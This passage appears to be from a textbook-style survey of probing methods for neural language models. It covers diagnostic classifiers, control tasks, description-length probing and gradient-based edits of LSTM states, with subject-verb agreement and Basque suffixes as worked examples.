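Inspecting units individually is possible with 15 units but impractical with 650, and it gives only impressions from a few examples. It also misses information spread over several units and can mislead when one unit has several functions. A classifier can combine all the units and be scored on thousands of examples. Hupkes and colleagues used a linear classifier because they wanted it only to read out information already in the hidden state, without doing complex computation of its own.

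They also noted the similarity to earlier work by Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016). *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* tested vectors that each summarise a whole sentence. Its classifiers predicted the sentence's length, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two words came first. With 1,000-dimensional vectors from an LSTM, the word-order classifier was 91% accurate.

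Adi and colleagues ran the same word-order test on a plain average of the sentence's word vectors. The average contains no record of word order, yet the classifier still reached 70%, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute this to the tendency of some words to come before others in natural language. The classifier also received the vectors of the two words it had to order, so it could learn such tendencies from its training examples.

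### Untrained networks as a baseline

The same problem can affect a classifier for grammatical number. Suppose a network's state identifies *keys* and *dogs* by two arbitrary, unrelated patterns. Given enough examples, a classifier could memorise that both patterns mean plural. It would score well even though the network had never grouped plural nouns together. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a state preserves its input without loss, a flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from it.

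One control is to train the same classifier on a network with random weights, which can't have learned any grammar. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs. Their classifiers, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the classifiers. The table gives percent accuracy on parts of speech and then on supertags, using the best LSTM layer. The trained model is a pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing a word's most frequent tag.

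| Labelled sentences | Trained language model | Untrained LSTM | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9 / 93.1 | 93.8 / 85.4 | 89.9 / 71.6 |
| 10% | 96.1 / 90.1 | 90.6 / 77.0 | 88.6 / 68.3 |
| 1% | 94.8 / 83.9 | 74.5 / 62.0 | 81.8 / 62.3 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind on parts of speech, so most of the 96.9% gives little evidence of what the language model learned in training. On supertags, the untrained network did slightly better than a forward-only language model, which scored 84.9%. The untrained encoder probably did better because it had access to the words on both sides. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below the most-frequent-tag rule, while the trained one lost only 2 points on parts of speech.

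Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of data could work out the neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorise which tags go with which combinations. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the state, and these did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. A random LSTM apparently preserves information about recent words fairly well, while training replaces some of it with information more useful for predicting text. The trained networks' advantage on tags therefore can't come from better access to the neighbouring words.

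### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang kept the network the same and changed the labels. They studied ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read in both directions. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence. *Keys* might count as an adverb throughout, and *dogs* as a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with such labels, so the classifier has to identify each word from the state and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones "selectivity". These are their results on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

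| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger classifier gains only a tenth of a point on the real task but more than 20 points on the random one, so most of its extra capacity evidently goes to memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most common way to restrain such classifiers at the time, but it didn't improve selectivity here. Even the linear classifier gets 71% on the random tags, so using a linear classifier doesn't rule out memorising.

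The classifier with the large hidden layer often mislabelled singular proper nouns, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural. The linear classifier made this error in grammatical number much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the more flexible classifier detects signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately, then combines them itself to predict a plural proper noun.

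Selectivity also changes comparisons between layers. A linear classifier was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points above the untrained LSTM's, but its selectivity was the highest of the three, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer's selectivity is higher because words are harder to identify from it, so a classifier has to rely more on the part-of-speech information the network encodes.

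Barez and colleagues now recommend reporting control-task results as standard, along with how stable the scores are across random seeds and data splits. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a much weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's control task. It reports accuracies between 69% and 91% for classifiers on 13 language models in a three-way task, and about 33%, or chance, after shuffling the labels. Shuffling leaves no rule that connects inputs to labels, so even a classifier that memorised every training example would score at chance on new ones. In Hewitt and Liang's design, a word such as *keys* keeps the same random tag in every sentence, so a classifier that memorises the tag can predict it correctly in new sentences.

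A good control preserves the shortcut that a classifier might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its classifiers predicted success merely from a state's position in the text. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main classifiers did better than their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar precaution, which moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another to preserve any link between label and position.

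Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two properties, the length of a grammatical dependency and a word's depth in the sentence structure. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, so the classifier learned random labels attached to words more easily than the real labels. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, which suggests they were learning something about both properties.

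Random-label controls are also harder to interpret when the probe is itself a capable language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets labels by prompting a model. The method scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, making it the least selective one tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A state that makes words easy to identify also makes random labels easier to predict, so the score again depends on both the state and the classifier.

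### Counting bits instead of errors

Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the training data to see a clear difference, and Hewitt and Liang had to reduce the size of the classifier. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced both adjustments with a single measure. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the network's states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A classifier helps because a label to which it assigns probability p takes −log2 p bits to send. In the worked example, "plural" takes 0.45 bits, against 1 bit if Bob considered both labels equally likely.

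Bob also needs the classifier, and sending it costs bits as well. Voita and Titov calculate the full cost in two ways:

- The variational code adds the cost of describing the classifier's weights. Weights that need little precision are cheap, and unnecessary ones can be removed. A simple rule therefore gives a short message.
- The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any classifier. Both sides train the same classifier on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A rule that is learnable from few examples gives a short message.

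They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a classifier that had two hidden layers. Sending the tags without any classifier would take about 5,100 kilobits. In the table, the first figure is for the real tags and the second for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
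| First LSTM layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy is misleading because it is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, even though only the real tags reflect grammar. Message length ranks them correctly, with shorter messages for the real tags. On the first LSTM layer, the message for the random tags is more than five times as long as the one for the real tags, though the accuracies are less than 6 points apart. The variational code also shows why, since the random tags need a larger classifier. Both classifiers started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and after pruning, the one for real tags kept 55 and 35 units, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260.

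Message length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten classifier settings on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed reversed which LSTM layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter message.

Voita and Titov then compared trained ELMo with a version whose LSTM weights were random, on a different set of sentences. For parts of speech, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones. The online code was 192 kilobits long with the trained weights and 294 with the random ones, so a 2-point difference in accuracy corresponded to a code about 50% longer. The method is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

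### Predicting the state from the features

Description length still measures one property at a time, and Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that such scores are hard to compare. In a speech network, their classifiers identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of categories, so the higher score doesn't mean that the speaker accounts for more of the state. Correlated properties are also hard to separate, since a classifier can predict a word's part of speech just by recognising the word.

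An "encoding probe" works in the opposite direction from a diagnostic classifier, using linear regression to predict the network's state from known features such as the speaker, sounds, words and syntax. Researchers then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much less of the variation in the states it explains. If syntax adds nothing once the words are known, removing it should make no difference.

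The two directions can give quite different results. In the top layers of a speech network fine-tuned to recognise speakers, a classifier could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline. But removing the sound features barely affected the regression, and the speaker accounted for almost all of the explained variation, so the sounds were decodable from a very small part of the state.

Shen and colleagues also tested BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. Removing the syntactic features made the regression worse even when it still had a vector for each word. This is evidence that the ability to decode words doesn't fully explain the ability to decode syntax. The size of each feature's contribution is less certain because it depends on how many dimensions represent the feature. In one speech network, compressing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their measured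 contribution to about 57%.

The share of the variation that a feature explains doesn't show how much, if at all, the feature affects the output. Shen and colleagues say that their method finds statistical associations and can't establish what role a feature plays in the network's computation. The same is true of classifiers with untrained baselines, control tasks or description lengths.

In the invented two-unit network, for example, unit S holds the subject's number but plays no part in choosing between *is* and *are*, yet it would do well under every control. A linear classifier could read the subject's number from S perfectly after a few examples, so the message would be short. The same classifier would fail on random labels for individual nouns, because S has only two values and is the same for *keys* and *dogs*. An encoding probe would need the subject's number to predict S, and that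 number would explain half the variation in the state if the other unit, which follows the latest noun, varied independently. None of these methods can show that the verb doesn't depend on S, because none changes a state and runs the network on from there.

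## Where and when an LSTM's state reveals the subject's number

A researcher can train a number classifier on any part of an LSTM's state, at any word of a sentence, to find out where the network holds the subject's number and for how long. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this with Gulordava and colleagues' English language model, which has two layers of 650 units. They first repeated the model's agreement test and got 78.1% on the original sentences and 70.7% on the nonce sentences, about three points below the published scores. The published script gave the same lower scores, and they could not explain the difference. They then looked for what goes wrong inside the network when it gives the wrong verb form the higher probability.

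### Ten classifiers for one network

For training, they took 1,000 sentences from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues, all with five words between subject and verb, as in *The keys to the cabinet over there are rusty*. They ran the language model on each sentence and saved five vectors per layer at every word: the hidden state h, the cell state c and the values of the three gates. They labelled every vector singular or plural, according to the main verb. They trained a separate classifier for each of the ten kinds of vector, five from each of the two layers, using all the words of the sentence, even those before the subject.

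Hupkes (2020), who co-wrote the study, later reported in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that the training sentences could contain attractors. Most probably had none, since attractors are rare in Wikipedia. A classifier could therefore do quite well in training by reading the number of the most recent noun.

The test sentences were split into two groups by whether the language model had given the correct or the wrong verb form the higher probability. Giulianelli and colleagues aimed for 100 sentences per group and always had at least 50. The table gives the classifiers' mean accuracy in percent, first for the sentences the model got right and then for those it got wrong. The means cover all word positions, in sets of sentences with five to seven words between subject and verb and attractors in various places.

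| Part of the state | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state h | 74 / 57 | 90 / 62 |
| Cell state c | 76 / 58 | 91 / 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 / 55 | 86 / 61 |
| Input gate | 68 / 56 | 86 / 60 |
| Output gate | 69 / 56 | 87 / 60 |

When the model chooses the right verb form, diagnostic classifiers recover the subject's number much more accurately from the second layer than from the first. Giulianelli and colleagues suggest that only the last layer reaches the level of abstraction that long-distance agreement needs. The last layer also feeds the output weights, so the number must reach that layer before the verb for the model to use it.

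Hupkes finds it somewhat surprising that the gates reveal the number so well, since their function is to control what enters and leaves memory. But each gate depends partly on the previous hidden state, so if that state contains the number, the gate's values can reflect it whether or not this serves any purpose.

Averaging over a whole sentence also hides how accuracy varies by position. In both groups, accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and again at the verb. The second peak is not evidence of memory, because by then the network has read the verb. Between the peaks, accuracy dropped and then, in the second layer, recovered on right-verb sentences but not on wrong-verb ones. The two groups diverged at the attractor, but not in sentences without one. The 65% for c on wrong-verb sentences therefore combines high accuracy near the subject and verb with much lower accuracy between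 them.

The chance score here is unclear because the study does not give the proportion of singular subjects in either test group. Giulianelli and colleagues use 50%, and Hupkes notes that the classifiers beat this even before the subject appears. She suggests that earlier words help; for example, *a* signals a singular noun. Another possible reason is that most subjects in the Wikipedia collection are singular. If the test groups had the same proportion, always answering "singular" would score 68%, better than any classifier in the table did on wrong-verb sentences.

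### Training at one word and testing at another

A single classifier for all positions has to find one pattern that works at every position. If the network stores the number one way at the subject and another way later, such a classifier will do badly at some words even though the state encodes the number. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each position and tested each one at every position. The resulting grid of accuracies is called a temporal generalisation matrix.

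The method comes from neuroscience, where King and Dehaene (2014) describe it for recordings of brain activity in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. In one of their experiments, people heard four identical sounds followed by either the same sound or a different one. From about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last sound, classifiers could distinguish the two cases from the brain's magnetic field. But each classifier worked only close to the moment on which it had been trained, because the brain was going through a series of different activity patterns. The high scores therefore lay along the diagonal of the matrix. A later response, to rare and frequent melodies, produced a filled square of high scores instead, because a classifier trained at one moment also worked at the others. A plain curve of accuracy over time would look much the same in both cases.

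A two-coordinate state shows how to read such a matrix. Suppose plural is (1, 0) and singular is (−1, 0) at the subject, but one word later plural is (0, 1) and singular is (0, −1). A classifier trained and tested at the same word is perfect. But the subject classifier uses only the first coordinate, which is 0 for both singular and plural at the later word, so its accuracy there is at chance. If plural at the later word were instead (−1, 0) and singular (1, 0), the subject classifier would be wrong every time. King and Dehaene discuss real cases of such reversals, including a classifier for an image's position that worked when the image appeared and fell below chance when it disappeared.

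A low score away from the diagonal doesn't always mean a new code, though. Suppose the number stays on the first coordinate but the whole state shifts by 3, so that plural is now 4 and singular is 2. The subject classifier labels both "plural" and scores 50%, although singular and plural are as far apart as before and in the same direction. For this reason, King and Dehaene advise against plain accuracy and prefer the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random plural example a higher score than a random singular one. In the shifted example, the AUC is 1. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* similarly states that a failure to generalise indicates a changed format only if the noise is stable over time.

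Giulianelli and colleagues' matrix shows how accurately classifiers trained at one position in a sentence read the subject's number at other positions. It covers the cell state of the second layer, in sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In *The keys to the cabinet over there are rusty*, *keys* is position 0, *cabinet* is position 3 and *are* is position 6. In sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form, the classifiers trained at the subject and at the verb did poorly elsewhere. Those trained at positions 1 to 5 worked well on one another's positions, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The classifier trained at position 4, just after the attractor, did best overall. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two codes for number, a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code that carries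 the number towards the verb.

The evidence for the deep code is good. In every sentence of this experiment, the attractor's number was the opposite of the subject's, so a classifier trained after *cabinet* could have learned to detect that noun's number and output the opposite. Such a classifier would be useless at positions 1 and 2, where the network hasn't processed *cabinet* yet. The classifiers trained at positions 4 and 5 worked at those earlier positions, so they must have learned something about the subject.

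The separate surface code is less certain. The state right after a noun differs in many ways from the state after *to* or *the*, and this general difference could cause the same poor scores even if the network stores number in the same way throughout. Still, *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* reports a similar pattern in another artificial network, where classifiers trained on early states worked only at neighbouring moments, while those trained on later states worked over a longer period.

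Giulianelli and colleagues built a second matrix at position 4, training a classifier on one part of the network and testing it on another. Hupkes reports that, for the second layer on right-verb sentences, classifiers trained and tested on the same vector scored 92% on h and 90% on c. One trained on c scored 85% on h, and one trained on h scored 89% on c. Some of this transfer follows from the LSTM's equations. The output gate is never negative and tanh keeps the sign of its input, so a coordinate of h never has the opposite sign to the same coordinate of c. The 92% on h also means that the number can already be decoded from the hidden state two words before the verb. On wrong-verb sentences, no part of either layer consistently held the subject's number.

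### Trouble before the attractor

Classifiers trained and tested at the same position did worse on wrong-verb sentences than on right-verb ones even at the subject and the word after it, before the attractor could have had any effect. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that an important part of the problem lies in how the network initially encodes the subject.

This fits with what the gates can do. Take a memory unit in which negative means singular, with a forget gate of 0.8 and an input gate of 0.2, and let a plural attractor propose +0.9:

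```
well-stored subject:    0.8 * (-0.9) + 0.2 * 0.9 = -0.54
weakly stored subject:  0.8 * (-0.2) + 0.2 * 0.9 = +0.02
```

The gates and the attractor are the same in both lines, but only the weakly stored subject loses its number.

A network could store a subject's number weakly because the noun itself doesn't show it. *Species* and *aircraft* have the same form in the singular and the plural, and a noun outside the model's vocabulary gives it no number to store. Giulianelli and colleagues don't say which nouns the failures involved. If many were of this sort, the low scores at the subject would still reflect weak storage, but they would mainly show that some sentences are hard for both the classifier and the language model. To test whether the state at the subject affects the verb, the researchers then edited that state and let the network continue.

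### No number, or the wrong number?

After the attractor, at positions 4 and 5, accuracy on wrong-verb sentences fell below chance. If the scores are reliable, the states must still contain information about number at this point, although Giulianelli and colleagues write that they contain "no information anymore". A classifier that gets no information about number will be right about half the time in a balanced set, but one that is right only 35% of the time would be right 65% of the time if someone reversed all its answers.

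The classifier had learned which pattern goes with a plural subject, and in the wrong-verb sentences it tended to find the pattern for the other number, probably the attractor's. If so, the number of *cabinet* has replaced the number of *keys* where the network normally stores the subject's number. Below-chance scores therefore suggest that the attractor overwrites the subject's number instead of just outweighing it at the output, although they can't rule out a second copy of the subject's number that the classifier gives little weight.

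There are two more mundane explanations, noise and an unbalanced test set. If the groups were about as large as in the first experiment, random guessing on 100 sentences would score between 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and the range would be wider with 50 sentences. As for the test set, if 60% of the wrong-verb sentences had plural subjects, which could happen if the language model favours singular verbs, a classifier that always answered "singular" would be 40% accurate, a kind of bias that AUC avoids.

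A later experiment on the same network makes the attractor explanation more likely. Hupkes describes how Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier at the subject, on every unit except two that hold number over long distances, and tested it at each later word. They used constructed sentences with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and measured AUC. Once the attractor appeared, the classifier consistently gave the attractor's number. They did not separate sentences where the model chose the correct verb from those where it chose the wrong one, so most of the network seems to encode the number of the latest noun even when the model chooses the correct verb.

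Jacqueline Harding, a co-author of the 2018 study, later defined the difference between a missing number and a wrong one in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). A network's states don't represent a property if they carry no information about it. A particular state misrepresents the property if the states in general carry that information, but the rest of the network treats this one as indicating the wrong value. Misrepresentation therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the state, and a classifier is only a stand-in for that. Harding instead tests for it by intervening on the state. If the state misrepresents the number, correcting the number and leaving everything else in the state unchanged should improve the output.

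*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of the definition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. For agreement errors, the difference between a missing number and a wrong one still matters in practice, because an edit large enough to supply a missing number may be too small to reverse a wrong one.

### Sorting sentences by the model's answer

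The comparison between right-verb and wrong-verb sentences is partly circular. The language model's output weights for *are* minus those for *is* form a linear classifier for number, which is built into the network and applied to the top layer's hidden state just before the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues sorted their sentences by whether this built-in classifier was right, then tested other classifiers on the two groups.

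If a diagnostic classifier learned exactly the weights the model uses to choose between the singular and plural verb, then at the last word before the verb it would score 100% on sentences where the model chose the right verb and 0% on sentences where it chose the wrong one, however the network stored the number. Real diagnostic classifiers learn different weights, but they are trained to separate singular from plural in the same hidden state, so their mistakes will tend to fall on the same sentences as the model's. Finding the wrong number in that state therefore comes close to restating that the model chose the wrong verb. The low scores at the subject are harder to explain this way, because the state still has to pass through the gates at five more words before the model chooses a verb.

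Hupkes suggests that the gap between the two groups is a sign that the classifiers found information the model uses. In the invented two-unit network, a classifier reading S, which has no effect on the verb, would do equally well on both groups. A gap is therefore evidence against the idea that the classifiers were reading something like S. This evidence isn't conclusive, because sentences with subjects like *species* would also produce a gap.

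### Wrong suffixes in Basque

A study of Basque from the same year seems to show the opposite, with the right information still readable when the network's answer is wrong. In Basque, the verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object, and suffixes on the nouns mark their role and number. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, removed these suffixes from the nouns of Wikipedia sentences, left the verbs intact and trained a bidirectional LSTM with 150 units to restore them. To choose the suffix *-ek*, for instance, the network had to identify the noun as the plural subject of a transitive verb. The suffix *-ak* can mark either a singular subject of a transitive verb or a plural object.

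They then trained classifiers with two hidden layers on the LSTM's states. On words whose suffix the LSTM had restored correctly, the classifiers were 95.0% accurate for number and 93.5% for case, the grammatical role that the suffix marks. Always choosing the most common answer would have given 67.3% and 61.7%. On words where the LSTM had chosen the wrong suffix, classifiers reached 74.7% for number and 69.7% for case. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the state largely contains the information needed for the right answer even when the network gets it wrong.

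The figures for the failures are weaker evidence than they look. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report how accurate always guessing the most common answer would be for those words. If the answers occurred in the same proportions as among the successes, the classifiers beat that baseline by only 7 or 8 points. A wrong suffix also needn't mean a wrong number. If the LSTM predicted the plural indirect-object suffix instead of the plural subject suffix, it got the number right and only the case wrong.

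The two studies also trained their classifiers differently. For the failures, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier on failures alone, and such a classifier can learn to undo the network's mistakes. If the state encoded every plural noun in the set as singular and every singular noun as plural, the classifier would learn the reversed code and score 100%. A classifier trained this way on the English wrong-verb sentences might well have scored above chance after the attractor too. So the two results don't conflict, and the Basque one doesn't show that the correct number survived in its usual form.

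Another of Ravfogel and colleagues' Basque experiments is closer to the English design. They used classifiers to predict whether a word belongs to the verb nearest to it, and compared the classifiers' accuracy when the LSTM chose the right suffix with their accuracy when it chose the wrong one. The table gives both accuracies, in that order, as percentages for sentences with three common verb forms.

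| Verb form | Linear classifier | One hidden layer | Most common answer, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *da* (is) | 70.2 / 56.2 | 75.6 / 69.3 | 62.4 |
| *zen* (was) | 66.5 / 52.8 | 75.4 / 71.5 | 61.9 |
| *ziren* (were) | 70.1 / 57.8 | 77.8 / 72.3 | 59.8 |

The linear classifier's accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower on the failures, worse than always guessing the most common answer. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect a causal link between working out which verb a word belongs to and choosing its suffix. The more flexible classifier's accuracy was only 4 to 6 points lower.

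Harding advises choosing between such results by matching the classifier to the part of the network that reads the state. The English model's output layer is linear, but the Basque LSTM passed its state through a hidden layer of 128 units before choosing a suffix, so the more flexible classifier is probably the better guide for the Basque model. Its results suggest that when the LSTM chose the wrong suffix, its state often still held the link between word and verb in a form that its output layer could in principle have read.

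## Editing the hidden state with a classifier's gradient

A diagnostic classifier's weights show which way to move a hidden state to change the classifier's prediction. Giulianelli and colleagues used this to edit the states they had previously only measured. When their LSTM gave the wrong verb form a higher probability, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. If the error arises because the network stores the subject's grammatical number poorly, improving the stored number at that point should produce more correct verbs. So they paused the network just after the subject, moved its state slightly towards the correct number, and then ran it on the rest of the sentence.

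### The procedure

They trained four classifiers, one for the hidden state h and one for the cell state c in each of the two layers. The training sentences were of the same kind as for the matrices, with an attractor three words after the subject. The test sentences were the 41 English originals and 369 nonce variants of Gulordava and colleagues. For each one, the procedure was:

1. Run the language model up to and including the subject, then stop.
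2. Let each classifier predict singular or plural from its own vector.
3. Compute the error, which is the difference between the prediction and the correct number for this sentence.
4. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the vector, meaning how fast the error would grow if each coordinate increased.
5. Move the vector a short way against the gradient, with a step size of 0.5 (a value they settled on by experiment).
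6. Let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as normal and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

Training a classifier changes its weights and leaves the states alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the state changes.

The two-coordinate classifier from earlier, with w = (2, -1) and b = 0, gave the state (0.6, 0.2) a 0.73 probability of being plural. Suppose the subject is in fact singular. Giulianelli and colleagues mention only the delta rule, which changes values in proportion to the error. This example uses cross-entropy, the same penalty as before but with natural logarithms, because its gradient is simply the predicted probability minus the correct one (0 for singular, 1 for plural), times w.

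```
gradient = (0.73 - 0) * (2, -1) = (1.46, -0.73)
new h = (0.6, 0.2) - 0.5 * (1.46, -0.73) = (-0.13, 0.57)
new w . h = 2 * (-0.13) - 0.57 = -0.83
new p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^0.83) = 0.30
```

The classifier now predicts "singular". If plural had been correct, the error would have been only −0.27, and the state would have moved to (0.87, 0.07), raising p from 0.73 to 0.84. The edits are therefore largest for states that the classifier gets wrong, while a state that it already classifies correctly and confidently barely changes.

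The strength of an edit depends on the penalty as well as the step size. If the penalty were half the squared error, the same step of 0.5 would lower p only to 0.65, and the classifier would still predict "plural".

In the real network, the edit can change all 2,600 numbers in the four vectors. An LSTM normally computes h from c and the output gate, but the edit changes each vector separately, using that vector's own classifier. The network then continues from a combination of h and c that it might never produce by itself.

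### "An official estimate issued in 2003"

Giulianelli and colleagues print the scores for one sentence, *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*, where the edit comes after *estimate*:

| Word | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| *official* | −11.05 | −11.05 |
| *estimate* | −8.426 | −8.426 |
| *issued* | −8.472 | −8.472 |
| *in* | −1.243 | −1.268 |
| *2003* | −3.951 | −3.970 |
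| *suggests* | −5.753 | −5.691 |
| *suggest* | −5.698 | −6.436 |

They label these numbers as perplexities, but a perplexity can't be negative. The numbers make sense as natural logarithms of probabilities, so a number closer to zero means a more probable word. Without the edit, the model slightly prefers the wrong form, *suggest*, by a factor of 1.06. With the edit, it prefers *suggests* by a factor of 2.1. Nearly all of the change comes from *suggest*, which loses more than half of its probability, while *suggests* gains about 6%.

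The score of *issued* is the same in both columns, although the word comes right after the subject, so the model had evidently computed that score before the edit. The edit could therefore affect the verb's score only through the states at *issued*, *in* and *2003*.

This error was easy to fix because the model's scores for the two forms were only 0.055 apart, and the edit shifted the difference by 0.80. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report how close the scores were for the other errors.

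They also checked that the edit didn't disrupt the model in general, by comparing perplexity with and without it on a small set of sentences, and found no strong differences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so lower is better. In the example, it works out to about 654 without the edit and 652 with it. This rules out serious damage to the state. It is weaker evidence against small side effects, because perplexity averages over every word and would hardly show a change that matters for only a few.

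### Three more sentences, and eighteen

The edit raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce sentences. These percentages correspond to going from 32 to 35 correct out of 41 original sentences, and from 261 to 279 out of 369 nonce sentences.

A gain of three sentences is weak evidence. Even if the edit corrected three errors and caused none, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each change were equally likely to help or hurt. The nonce result is stronger, but each original sentence has nine nonce versions with the same structure, so a gain of 18 could come from as few as two structures. Both figures are net gains, and the study doesn't report how many correct answers became wrong.

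The edit removed a third of the errors on the original sentences (three of nine) and a sixth of those on the nonce sentences (18 of 108). Most errors remained even though the edit used the correct answer. An attractor later in the sentence may have overwritten the number again, or the step may have been too small. So the model probably makes some of its errors because it stores the number incorrectly at the subject, but the experiment doesn't show what share.

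Giulianelli and colleagues also used classifiers for every part of the state to track the edit's effects inside the network. The classifiers for h and c did better at the subject, since the edit was designed to achieve this. The improvement lasted as the network processed later words, and in some cases grew. It also appeared in the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

They take this as a sign that the edit changed how the LSTM processes the sentence, but the change in the verb is much better evidence, because some of this would happen with almost any edit. The gates at each word depend on the previous hidden state, so a change to h will normally affect them. And a cell whose forget gate is near 1 keeps whatever it contains, whether or not the network uses it. In the invented two-unit network, for instance, an edit to S would last without affecting the choice between *is* and *are*.

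### Missing comparisons

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their classifiers pick up features "actually used by the LSTM", rather than quirks of a high-dimensional space that happen to correlate with the labels. This is hard to judge from their experiments, because they report only edits towards the correct grammatical number, and none towards the wrong number or in a random direction.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes comparison with a random control as the usual practice in such experiments. A good control here would move the state the same distance as the real edit, but along a random direction, one way for plural subjects and the opposite way for singular ones. This would probably do little, because in 650 dimensions only about 4% of a random push typically lies along any particular direction. But a gain of three sentences is also small, and without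 the control nobody knows how many a random push would have gained.

Editing the hidden state towards the wrong number would be more informative than editing it towards the correct one, which can raise accuracy only on sentences that the model gets wrong. There were nine of those among the originals and 108 among the nonce sentences. An edit towards the wrong number would test the 32 original and 261 nonce sentences that the model gets right. If the network takes the number from where the classifiers find it, accuracy should fall well below the unedited model's 78.1% on the originals and 70.7% on the nonce sentences.

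Another problem is that about 16 of the 41 original test sentences, and so 144 of the nonce sentences, test agreement between two verbs. In *It presents the case for marriage equality and states*, the first agreeing word is *presents*, not a subject noun. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the whole set as sentences with a subject and a verb, and say they edited after the subject. Here that could mean after *It* or after *presents*, and they don't say which.

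The difference matters because the classifiers were trained on ordinary subject-verb sentences. If the edit comes after *It*, the network then reads *presents*, which shows the number again and could reinforce the edit or make it unnecessary. If the edit comes after *presents*, the classifiers would read a state that has just taken in a verb. The study gives no separate results for the two constructions, so either could account for most of the gain. Some of the original verb-verb sentences are also ambiguous, and pushing the state towards the labelled answer on those could raise the score without correcting a mistake.

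### Can the network read it, or does it normally read it?

Even with all of these comparisons, a successful edit would not show how the network normally carries information about number, because the network may respond to number information written into its hidden state even if it normally uses a different pathway.

Take a coordinate that is +0.05 after plural subjects and −0.05 after singular ones. As in the first worked example, its output weights are −2 to *is* and +2 to *are*. Just before the verb, the coordinate normally makes one form only 1.2 times as likely as the other, so larger signals elsewhere will usually decide. But it separates singular from plural perfectly, so a classifier may rely on it. Suppose the classifier gives it a weight of 3, and the edit pushes a value of +0.05 towards singular:

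```
p(plural) = sigmoid(3 * 0.05) = 0.54
new value = 0.05 - 0.5 * 0.54 * 3 = -0.76
```

After the edit, the coordinate makes *is* about 20 times as likely as *are*, so a signal that was weak is now strong enough to determine the verb. The network can use this coordinate to determine grammatical number, but it may not normally rely on it.

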